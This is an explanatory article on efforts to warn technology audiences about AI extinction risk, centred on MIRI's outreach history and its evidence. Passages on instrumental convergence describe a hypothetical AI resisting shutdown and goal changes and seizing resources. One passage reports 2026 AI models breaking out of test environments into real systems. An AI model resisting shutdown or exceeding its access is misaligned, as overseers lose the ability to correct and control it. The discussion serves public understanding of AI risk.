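# Outreach on AI risk to general technology audiences: strategies, objections and effectiveness

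## What outreach on AI risk is and whom it addresses

Outreach on AI risk is the effort to make people outside the field of AI safety aware that advanced AI might cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and to persuade some of them to act. It has included conferences, books, blog posts, talks at technology companies, open letters and, most recently, election spending. Since the 2000s, much of it has been aimed at people who work in technology or follow it closely but don't research AI safety: programmers, product staff, founders, investors and readers of technology media. Advocates have disagreed about whom to approach and what to tell them, and some have at times concluded that they should do less outreach.

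In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no argument for its conclusion.

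### The argument that advocates try to convey

The usual argument has three steps. First, AI may come to exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, a level advocates call superintelligence. Second, great ability does not guarantee good aims. Third, most aims, good or bad, give a capable system reason to keep itself running and gather power. If all of this is true and nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the aims its makers intend (the alignment problem), building one could end with humans permanently losing control.

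Whether and when AI will overtake people is a matter of forecasting. In the fall of 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas. Their median estimate was nine years, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, though one researcher expected it to take 52 years. The group was small and had already chosen to work on the danger, so its estimates mostly reflect how urgent the matter looks to advocates.

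The standard reference on the aims of AI systems is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal." Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and "final goal" to mean one that a system pursues for its own sake. His deliberately silly examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. Many people who first hear the thesis object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that such a life is pointless, or would understand what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes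 to understand them. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing among other things that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong about this, and the organization turned to alignment around 2003.

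The claim about power rests on what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of capable systems would probably pursue them. A system with a goal for next year will do better at it if it is still running then, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. It will also do better if its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to resist anyone who would change it. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything, so it has a reason to acquire them too. Bostrom applied this even to a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using spare resources to recount them, because each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would have no reason to stop if using the resources had no downside and it had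 nothing better to do.

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in 2008 and called these tendencies "basic drives." Bostrom thought "drive" was misleading because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good reason to.

Together, the two theses raise the worry that an AI system could harm people without malice. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might act against humans because they could switch it off and because their bodies and surroundings are material it could use. It might cooperate while this helps the calculation and turn on people when it no longer does. Bostrom therefore warned against treating such cooperation as a guarantee of safety.

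Bostrom's claims are more limited than some retellings suggest. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. He also allowed that a system with powerful rivals, or without easy ways to expand, might not gain enough from gathering more resources to make it worthwhile. A listener can accept both theses and still doubt the conclusion, if they expect engineers to get the aims right. Bostrom thought it "probably technically easier" to build a machine that values digits of pi than one that values human welfare, and MIRI judges that present knowledge of alignment falls far short of what superintelligence would require. The argument depends heavily on these judgments about engineering, which do not follow from either thesis.

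### Direct outreach, indirect outreach and field-building

Even in this short form, the argument requires a newcomer to accept several unfamiliar ideas in a row. Advocates use the term "inferential distance" for the number of such steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's conclusion. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that speakers habitually underestimate it. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists learn early to give simplicity great weight. Someone without that training will find the same remark mildly interesting at best, and a biologist who treats it as decisive will look arrogant. If a speaker makes a claim without first establishing the ideas it depends on, Yudkowsky wrote, "the audience just thinks you're crazy." He traced the habit to human evolution in small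 bands where everyone shared the same background knowledge. This explanation is speculative, but the advice to start from what the audience already believes does not depend on it.

In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organization, distinguished "direct" from "indirect" outreach. Direct outreach presents the problem of controlling superintelligence, as in a talk on the subject at a software company. Indirect outreach spreads other ideas that might prepare people to understand that problem, such as careful reasoning or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. A workshop on common errors of judgment is indirect, even if its organizers hope that some participants will later take an interest in AI.

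Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or resources of people working on AI safety, for instance through courses, fellowships and grants. The Center for AI Safety lists it separately from advocacy when describing its mission. In practice the two overlap, since courses need applicants, and someone has to tell potential applicants about the subject.

### Four audiences

Discussions of outreach often treat as one audience several groups that can do quite different things about AI risk.

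Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and advocates want them to do alignment research. MIRI has long treated researchers as a separate audience, and its *2013 in Review* (2014) counted outreach to them as part of its research activities. Advocates also ask researchers for restraint, such as working more slowly or refusing to build the most capable systems. Jacob Coxon did the latter in September 2026, when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported his charge that the companies were racing toward a superintelligence able to improve itself.

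The general technology audience is larger and has less direct control. A programmer at a payments company cannot halt the training of an AI model and is unlikely to publish alignment research soon. Advocates hope that a minority will move into safety research or the jobs that support it, and that others will give money or raise the subject with colleagues. MIRI described its past efforts as outreach to "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work." The value of reaching such people lies mostly in what they do years later, so an organizer who has just given a talk has very little evidence of whether it was worthwhile.

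Advocates want money and companies from founders and investors. *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had both made fortunes in technology, as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. One supporter or opponent in this group can matter more than many programmers. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman supplied more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that set out to discourage AI regulation.

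Advocates seek political support from the general public, and by the autumn of 2026 they had a good deal of it in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent favored making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. We can infer little from this national sample about programmers, who know more about software and may owe their salaries to AI. Trends in public opinion also differ by political group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among American liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent.

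### Four measures of success

An organizer can count how many people a message reached, how many changed their beliefs, and how many changed their careers or giving. The ultimate goal is to make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can observe that effect directly. Changes in beliefs, careers and risk should each be compared with what would have happened without the outreach, and the difference is the counterfactual effect.

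Reach is the easiest of these to measure and probably the easiest to overrate. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributed much of the difference to timing, since opposition to data centers had already turned many Americans against the industry, and noted that a large audience is not evidence that a warning is true. The companies did not stop either. Axios reporters, writing that same week in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), described them as going "full speed ahead" while all but begging for regulation or a global pause.

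Survey data from the same month suggest that reach and belief can be only loosely connected. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39 percent of US adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The poll's margin of error was 3 points, so the rise may be noise. The question also covers every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so a respondent could answer yes without having thought about extinction.

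Outreach can do well on early measures, such as audience size and career changes, without reducing the risk from AI. Suppose a charity makes a film about AI risk for programmers. Half a million of them watch it, and a follow-up survey finds that 50,000 now consider the danger serious. Sixty change jobs. Twenty join safety research groups, though fifteen of those were already applying and would have joined anyway. The other forty conclude that AI will be very powerful and want to help build it, so they join a leading AI company and spend the next few years making its models more capable. The charity can report half a million viewers and sixty career changes, but the film's counterfactual effect is five more safety researchers and perhaps forty more engineers speeding up AI development. It may well have increased the risk.

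### From the early summits to the alarm of 2026

From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, concentrated on building communities interested in existential risk and careful reasoning. It also ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, until selling it to Singularity University in December 2012. In early 2013 it cut its outreach significantly. Interest surged soon afterwards. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking drew wider attention to the subject. A conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI followed in 2015. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, advocates turned increasingly to the general public. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the extinction statement followed in May. Its organizers wrote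 in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the danger further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice publicly without seeming extreme. MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Coxon resigned in September, and public attention to AI risk surged. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) compared the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which smoldered within their own community and mostly went out.

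Advocates still disagree about strategy, even though AI risk has received wide attention. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "AI safety advocates clash over strategy" on November 10, 2026. Disagreements about outreach to technology audiences concern whether hearing the argument changes technical people's minds, whether those who change their minds go on to do useful work, and whether outreach helped start the race between AI companies that many advocates now want to slow.

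## Persuading technologists directly, or teaching general reasoning first

In its early years, MIRI mostly presented the argument about superintelligence directly to technologists. From about 2008, Yudkowsky spent much of his time teaching people to reason carefully, hoping they would judge the argument better when they met it. MIRI ran both kinds of outreach at once for several years. By early 2014, Muehlhauser had concluded that teaching reasoning brought in more useful people, and he published the limited evidence he had for this.

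### The Singularity Summits

MIRI's main direct effort was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it ran from 2006 to 2012. The name refers to the idea that smarter-than-human AI, or ever faster technological change, will transform the world beyond recognition. According to *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), an announcement of the third conference, the philanthropy executive Tyler Emerson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the summit to build a community that would discuss and act on long-term issues.

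The first Summit was a single day at Stanford in May 2006. The event listing *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006) advertised free admission and about 1,800 seats. Later Summits lasted two days and, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, usually had about 25 speakers and an audience of more than 800 scientists, entrepreneurs, academics and others. By 2010 they were also expensive. The Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised tickets at $485 for early buyers and $685 at the door, with a discount for anyone who had given MIRI $1,000 or more. People who paid that much were already interested in future technology.

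For a small organization, this was a reasonable way to meet rich and capable people who liked the subject. Thiel is the best example, although he came before the first Summit. An encyclopedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), reports that he matched donations of up to $100,000 in a drive that ended in February 2006, and lists the Stanford event among the stated uses of the money. In an email that appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson wrote that Thiel had joined partly because he was very impressed by the institute's aims, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work." If Emerson was right, a direct case about AI had won over one of the most important early donors. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, though Thiel stopped giving in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits, has given about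 the same amount and cites MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk.

Research also benefited somewhat. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes the Summit as starting to make a profit and "sometimes" bringing top researchers to work on problems related to AI. It names three speakers who later did relevant work: the philosopher David Chalmers, Stephen Omohundro and the economist James Miller. It's hard to know how much credit the conference deserves. Omohundro was already interested in the subject, since his 2007 talk was about self-improving AI. Founders of AI companies also met backers through these circles, which some people later held against the whole effort.

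The Summits were a poor test of direct outreach because most of the talks were about other subjects. In 2012 the audience heard Temple Grandin on how different people think, Steven Pinker on the history of violence and Linda Avey on personal genomics. An observer who had followed MIRI since 2005 wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the conference had always been off-topic for the organization. He thought it was valuable as publicity, because well-known scientists who spoke there seemed to vouch for MIRI's seriousness even if they did not share its views. One donor commented that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with MIRI. Someone could sit through two days of a Summit and hear the argument about superintelligence only once or twice, so the large audiences are weak evidence of how many technologists would accept it.

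### Why MIRI cut back in 2013

MIRI presented the sale of the Summit in December 2012 as a success. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser looked back on twelve years of building a movement and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He wrote that MIRI now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it had the money to hire them.

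A few months later MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for putting much less effort into public outreach. First, its staff were unsure whether more outreach had high marginal value. MIRI's events had already reached thousands of people and greatly enlarged its network, but further events might mostly reach the same sort of people. Second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were taking up the subject, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. The Cambridge center had drawn wide press coverage in November 2012, though a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* pointed out that it had no funding yet.

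MIRI also hoped to avoid having to persuade people by stating parts of the alignment problem as mathematics. A mathematician with the right background can work on a clearly stated problem without thinking it socially important. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

The year's workshops made Muehlhauser less hopeful about this. He explained why to Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, in *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014). He said that people who treated the problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing it could use. Those who had contributed most were thinking about how an AI would use the result. He concluded that he still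 had to get people to care.

### What the talks of 2013 produced

Muehlhauser's outreach review for 2013 is the most detailed account of what direct outreach to technology companies achieved in this period. That year, MIRI staff gave talks on controlling superintelligence at Facebook (20 people), the search startup Quixey (40) and the software-hosting company Heroku (15). They also spoke at Stanford (40), Oxford (30) and the Effective Altruism Summit (50). The attendance figures are Muehlhauser's guesses from memory.

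He knew of donations that had followed from the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit. He had no specific evidence that any of the other talks had helped MIRI's mission, except by keeping it in touch with people it already knew. He had not strongly expected such evidence so soon, but still counted its absence as "non-negligible evidence" that the talks had done no good.

MIRI's other direct efforts fared no better with strangers. About 65 people attended an event in April to mark the organization's new name, and about 75 attended a September launch for James Barrat's book on AI risk, *Our Final Invention*. Most attendees were close friends of MIRI. Staff invited several major journalists to each event, but neither led to a major story. Muehlhauser's review of Barrat's book drew about 8,500 page views in a month and led to at least 20 purchases. The newsletter gained fewer than 900 subscribers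 over the year, on a base of about 9,000. Website traffic roughly doubled after the change of name and address, and Muehlhauser thought the site clearly worthwhile. He also valued social media, but only for keeping existing supporters engaged.

He was most critical of networking events. As far as he could tell, conversations there about superintelligence had "produced negligible value," although staff had tried several ways of presenting the material. He thought the inferential distance was too great for people who were not already familiar with subjects such as effective altruism, the study of reasoning or global catastrophes.

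Muehlhauser linked these results to MIRI's early years, when Yudkowsky appealed directly to people. Some helpful people found his work this way, but the appeal selected for "interest in future technology" rather than the ability to reason well. When Yudkowsky argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, or that most goals would give it reason to seek power, the replies were typically "akin to the output of a free association task." For example, a listener told that an AI might resist being switched off could respond with a film about robots or a remark about how often computers crash, without engaging with any step of the argument.

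This claim is about who turns up, while the claim about inferential distance is about what listeners have yet to learn, which a longer talk or a good book might teach them. If most of the audience enjoy speculation and don't much care whether an argument holds, a better talk will not help, and the remedy is to attract different people.

### The essays and the fan fiction

Yudkowsky tried to attract them with two long works. The Sequences, a series of essays on the community website Less Wrong, explain how people reason badly and how they might do better. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry grows up with a scientist for a father and investigates magic by experiment. Muehlhauser wrote that both works mainly selected for readers interested in improving their reasoning. In his experience, these readers were more likely to do something useful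 when they later heard the case about AI.

This approach still makes the direct argument, but later. A reader comes for the story, or for help with thinking, and picks up habits such as asking what evidence would count against a belief. Later, the reader encounters the idea that human values are complicated and hard to write down correctly. When someone then brings up superintelligence, less of the argument is unfamiliar. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* described MIRI's plan similarly, saying that Yudkowsky first gathered people who could think well about the future, and then MIRI started pushing on AI again.

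In 2013 MIRI gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the novel's first 17 chapters. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, so readers who want to continue have to open that chapter online. Chapter 17 got many more visits than the chapters around it, and Muehlhauser estimated from this that the paperbacks were sending 100 to 400 people a month to the website. This is a good way to measure whether people finished the paperback and wanted more, though not whether any of them came to care about AI.

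For that, he relied on asking people. When he saw someone first help MIRI, for example by donating or contributing research, he typically asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends or something they had produced. The most common answer was the novel, followed by the Sequences. A year later MIRI called the novel "a surprisingly effective outreach tool." In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser added that the people who had contributed most to its research had read the Sequences, which seemed to help them.

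*The Singularity Wars* was more ambivalent. It considered the work on rationality highly successful at bringing in committed researchers and organizers, but a distraction for an organization whose purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. The work also took much more staff time than a talk at Heroku, which took one person an afternoon. MIRI kept paying Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, while he wrote the novel.

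### How much the company talks could show

The lack of results from the company talks matters only if a worthwhile talk would probably have produced some. The three talks reached about 75 people. Suppose each listener had a 1 percent chance of becoming useful, whether by donating, doing research or bringing in somebody else who did. Then each had a 99 percent chance of doing nothing, and the chance that all 75 did nothing is 0.99 multiplied by itself 75 times:

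0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47

If each of the 75 listeners had a 1 percent chance of becoming useful, MIRI would have had a 47 percent chance of seeing no result. With a 3 percent chance per listener, that falls to 0.97⁷⁵, or about 10 percent. The lack of results is therefore decent evidence against a success rate of 3 percent or more, but weak evidence against 1 percent. Someone who began the year evenly split between "these talks are useless" and "one listener in a hundred becomes useful" should have ended it at odds of about two to one in favor of useless. Muehlhauser's phrase "non-negligible evidence" seems about right for that shift, which does not justify much confidence.

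A rate of 1 percent would also have been well worthwhile. Three talks would then have yielded an average of 0.75 useful people, at a time when MIRI counted fewer than five people in the world working full-time on alignment.

Including Stanford and Oxford brings the number of listeners to about 145. The chance of seeing no successes then falls to 23 percent at a 1 percent success rate, and to about 1 percent at a 3 percent success rate. A high success rate therefore looks very unlikely, if students and academics respond to such a talk roughly as programmers do.

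The calculation assumes that each listener decides independently, but colleagues talk to each other. If a respected engineer at one of these companies had taken up the subject, several others might have followed, and otherwise perhaps nobody would have. This clustering makes a year with no successes more likely at the same average success rate, so such a year is even weaker evidence that the rate is low.

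It also assumes that Muehlhauser would have heard about any result within months, which is harder to believe. A programmer who leaves a talk mildly worried may read about the subject for a year, then study mathematics for two more before applying for a research job. If only a quarter of the eventual results were visible by the time of the review, the chance of seeing none from the company talks rises to 83 percent if the true rate is 1 percent, and to 57 percent if it is 3 percent.

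That delay complicates the comparison with the Effective Altruism Summit. Muehlhauser may have been right to attribute the donations to the shorter inferential distance, but many people at such a meeting are already looking for somewhere to give money. A donation is also about the fastest response an audience can make and the easiest to trace. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists Quixey as a backer of that fundraiser, two years before the talk there, so some of the 40 listeners may have already known of MIRI and made up their minds.

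### The people nobody asked

Tracing first contacts has a different weakness. Muehlhauser asked only people who had already done something useful, so he learned where successes came from but not how often each kind of outreach succeeded. Suppose a novel reaches 500,000 readers and 50 of them become useful, while a series of talks reaches 500 listeners and one of them does. Of those 51 people, 50 would say they first heard of MIRI through the novel and one through the talks, even though the talks succeeded with one listener in 500 and the novel with one reader in 10,000.

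The novel might still be the better investment, since it can reach far more people than any speaker. To settle that, MIRI would have needed to know what each useful person had cost and how many of them would have turned up anyway. People who enjoy a long story about scientific method may be the sort who would have come across the argument about AI a year later by another route. Asking people only about their first contact also overlooks what influenced them later. A donor who started with the novel but changed their mind after reading a paper on superintelligence would count as a success for indirect outreach.

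The direct route did bring some people in. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* named Edwin Evans and Louie Helm among the "useful and non-crazy people" who had come through MIRI's writings about AI, "but not enough of them." Evans alone has donated $639,196. The post's writer had stumbled on MIRI's website in 2005 and assumed that others would do the same. In the discussion, he conceded that the work on rationality had done much better at bringing in good people. His new view rests on the same kind of impression as Muehlhauser's, but he had previously leaned the other way.

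MIRI's observation that its best contributors had read the Sequences is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky wrote them and did much to decide which problems MIRI worked on and what counted as progress. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge other people's ability by how far they agreed with things he found obvious. Yudkowsky answered that he could see how it would look that way from outside. If Steinhardt had a point, readers of the Sequences would tend to do well by MIRI's standard whether or not the essays had improved their reasoning.

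### Too many steps, or the wrong presentation

Steinhardt also doubted Muehlhauser's diagnosis and suggested, when they spoke in January 2014, that cultural distance and poor communication were perhaps a bigger obstacle than inferential distance. They were discussing AI researchers, not programmers in general, but the disagreement applies to any technical audience.

Steinhardt would have begun with harm from badly engineered systems. Autonomous systems are becoming more common and people rely on them more each year, so engineers need ways to rule out unacceptable errors. A listener can accept all of this without any view on superintelligence. Steinhardt himself disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, one of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website, but still thought AI safety was a really important problem. On this view, MIRI was asking people to accept claims far from what they already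 believed, which they didn't need to do to care about AI safety.

Muehlhauser had once drafted a case along these lines, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs." He thought it worthwhile and agreed that most researchers would find it more compelling. Some people he knew disliked it because they expected it to draw researchers into work of little value. Making the message easier to accept does carry this risk. If the danger lies in systems that nobody can safely test and correct, someone who comes to care about reliable software in general may never work on that problem.

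Steinhardt also defended his own explanation. Researchers would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, but when he asked, they had read nothing on the question. They had never thought about the usual arguments, so they were not rejecting them for informed reasons. He found their attitude reasonable because, he said, long-range forecasts have a poor record and a researcher's daily work does not depend much on whether human-level AI is 30 or 100 years off.

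They came closer to agreement on Yudkowsky's style. Steinhardt thought his essays were good at "evangelizing for a particular view," and that skeptical people don't necessarily want that. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky wrote partly to be exciting and fun to read. If Steinhardt was right, the Sequences select for people who like Yudkowsky's style as well as for an interest in reasoning, and they put off some of the careful technical readers whom MIRI most wanted.

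Participants in the October meeting had also disagreed more broadly about how hard it is to persuade people. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and now chief executive of Anthropic, thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety with useful action. Yudkowsky replied, "No, it is hard." Karnofsky accepted that people were saying little of value about AI safety, but he thought this was normal for a subject with no standing and that people would get much smarter about it once it had some. He urged MIRI to raise the issue's profile among the right academics.

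### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

The next fifteen months went largely as Karnofsky and Amodei had expected. In the summer of 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the direct argument at book length. MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, from July 2015, describes Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman as readily citing the book. Gates said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. By mid-2014, Muehlhauser had heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what their students could do about the problem. He credited the Oxford and Cambridge groups, the new Future of Life Institute, and conversations that Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was having at conferences.

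In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI academics, industry researchers and people who studied long-term risk. *An Astounding Year*, written by an attendee from MIRI, says he had expected to spend the time answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found "a rapidly-formed consensus" that there were many challenges ahead, and a shared wish to work on them. The discussions led to a widely signed open letter and a list of research priorities that drew heavily on MIRI's work. Musk gave $10 million for research grants. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, held its first workshop on safety and ethics the same year.

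MIRI had little to do with the publicity. Its own outreach shrank in 2014, as planned, while outreach by others "massively increased." It did host Bostrom at Berkeley on his book tour and sent papers on its technical agenda to the Puerto Rico conference. Its full-time research staff grew from one to three in 2014.

These events count against the view that technical people need long training in careful reasoning before they can take the argument seriously. The Future of Life Institute had picked its guests for their standing in AI, not for an interest in rationality, and many of them were quickly persuaded. Prestige and presentation seem to explain this better than anything MIRI had done to prepare them. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* says that before 2015, reviewers had more than once rejected its papers as interesting but too strangely motivated. Publishing became much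 easier after well-known people took up the subject, though MIRI partly credited recent progress in the AI industry as well.

Muehlhauser could fairly answer that he had predicted some of this. MIRI cut back on outreach partly because it expected Oxford and Cambridge to do it better, and by mid-2014 he had become more confident in that decision. He had also classed Bostrom's book in advance as outreach to researchers, because it was a scholarly work. The audience in Puerto Rico consisted largely of professional scientists, who are presumably better than most people at following an argument. His complaint had been about people who turn up because they like future technology, and neither the book's reception nor the conference tested whether he was right about them. They also didn't show whether a talk at a company like Heroku would go better in 2015 than it had in 2013.

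The older outreach may also have contributed to the change. MIRI thought that a good part of the momentum could "plausibly be traced back" to exchanges at early Summits or on blogs. That is probably true for a few people, such as Tallinn, who spoke at two Summits and helped found both the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute. But MIRI made the remark while thanking its donors just before a fundraiser, and it did not try to estimate how much of the momentum would have existed without the Summits.

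As interest in AI risk rose, MIRI shifted its outreach toward AI researchers instead of returning to its old audience. In its review of 2015, MIRI said it had "deemphasized" outreach but still expected it to bring in donors and future researchers. Rob Bensinger, answering questions online for MIRI in 2016, estimated that staff spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. Total outreach was probably growing because the organization was, but staff now spent more of that time talking with AI research groups and preparing joint work. Their earlier focus had been spreading ideas about safety among thinkers and futurists. Bensinger said researchers had become easier to interest in the problem, which increased the need for academic outreach. He thought safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed than MIRI to talk to skeptics and newcomers.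 MIRI still put research ahead of persuasion in 2016, but it reversed that order in 2024.

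## The case for restraint in public engagement

MIRI cut back on outreach in 2013 mostly because of its own position in a small field. Many other people who worried about AI also avoided the public during the 2010s, and several of them explained why in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation and advocates were asking one another whether they had waited too long. Some reasons for avoiding the public depended on most people never having heard of AI risk, and they stopped being persuasive once the subject became widely known. Other reasons apply to any large audience and matter more now that AI risk has one.

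### First impressions

People working on alignment have historically been very cautious about outreach, "possibly too much so," according to *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, an answer on the volunteer-run website AISafety.info. They feared that outreach would give a bad impression of the subject and draw mass attention to the wrong things.

People who worry about first impressions assume that audiences judge an unfamiliar subject by the first version they meet and rarely go back to check. A programmer who first hears about alignment in a sensational video about killer robots may skip a careful talk on it two years later. While the field was tiny, one clumsy speaker could also harm the reputation of everyone in it. Waiting seemed less harmful, since a better speaker could always come along later.

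One concern is that outreach may attract people who do harm. In a 2023 discussion on Less Wrong, one participant called every additional person a liability and thought the smartest and richest recruits could do the most damage, deliberately or by accident. Some advocates worry specifically about speeding up AI development, which they think outreach has already done.

Rob Miles, who has made YouTube videos about AI safety since 2017, tries to avoid leaving bad impressions by releasing a video only if it should be the best one on its topic. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast interview, he explained that he saw no reason to make a video if he would send a curious person to somebody else's. He produces much less as a result, working slowly, sometimes abandoning a video partway through, and keeping no regular schedule. He could work this way because individual supporters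 and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on catastrophic risks, paid for his work, so he didn't depend on YouTube, which favors people who upload often. Some of his technical videos had still drawn close to a million views, and he thought people overestimate how much a speaker has to simplify.

The rule is less strict than it sounds. A video can qualify by being the best for one audience, such as working programmers, and *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* suggests a lower standard for podcasts and an even lower one for talks. Where no good explanation exists, a decent one would be the best. The rule therefore left most topics open in 2017, and it has become stricter as other people have made good material. It would have allowed MIRI to speak at Heroku, but it should discourage yet another general introduction to AI risk.

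Most people have already heard something about AI risk, so fear of making a bad first impression is no longer much reason to stay silent. Speakers still have reason to be careful, because new outreach can change people's existing impression for better or worse. AISafety.info advises newcomers to start with low-profile projects, ask people they trust for criticism, and seek larger audiences only if the early work goes well.

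### Too few people, and no role for the public

In the early 2000s, many people who worried about AI expected a small group to build it, perhaps in a basement, because they thought insight mattered far more than money. They also expected a sudden takeoff, in which an AI improves itself from unremarkable to superintelligent before anyone outside the project can react. If both expectations were right, regulators would not find the project in time and voters would have no chance to respond. Someone who believed this had good reason to work on alignment and ignore public opinion.

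A few large companies now build the leading AI systems, at enormous expense and under wide public attention, which refutes the idea that such systems would come out of a basement. A sudden takeoff could still happen inside one of these companies, but advocates can try to influence a known company, its staff and its government beforehand. Expecting a fast takeoff is therefore no longer a good reason to leave the public out, though it may be a reason to reach them sooner.

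Other advocates expected public attention but doubted they were the right people to deal with it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined DeepMind in 2020, had long expected the subject to go mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall as a result. He did not think he wrote persuasively enough to do much about that. He chose instead to talk in detail with small groups and to advise people making important decisions, which was a major reason he went to work at an AI company. In 2023 he judged that this had gone fairly well, but admitted that outsiders would see little evidence of it.

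There were also very few people to do the work. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute once began designing a way to test public messages about catastrophic risk. According to someone who worked there, the institute had dozens of projects like this that each deserved its own organization, and it could spare about a fifth of one junior employee's time. The project went nowhere. The institute's senior staff were busy with work such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which the same person still considered a better use of their time.

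These are good reasons for a particular researcher not to become a spokesperson, but weaker reasons for a whole field to have none, since funders could have hired good communicators. The field lacked skilled communicators partly because it had done little to recruit them. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks.

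### Whether restraint left advocates unprepared in 2023

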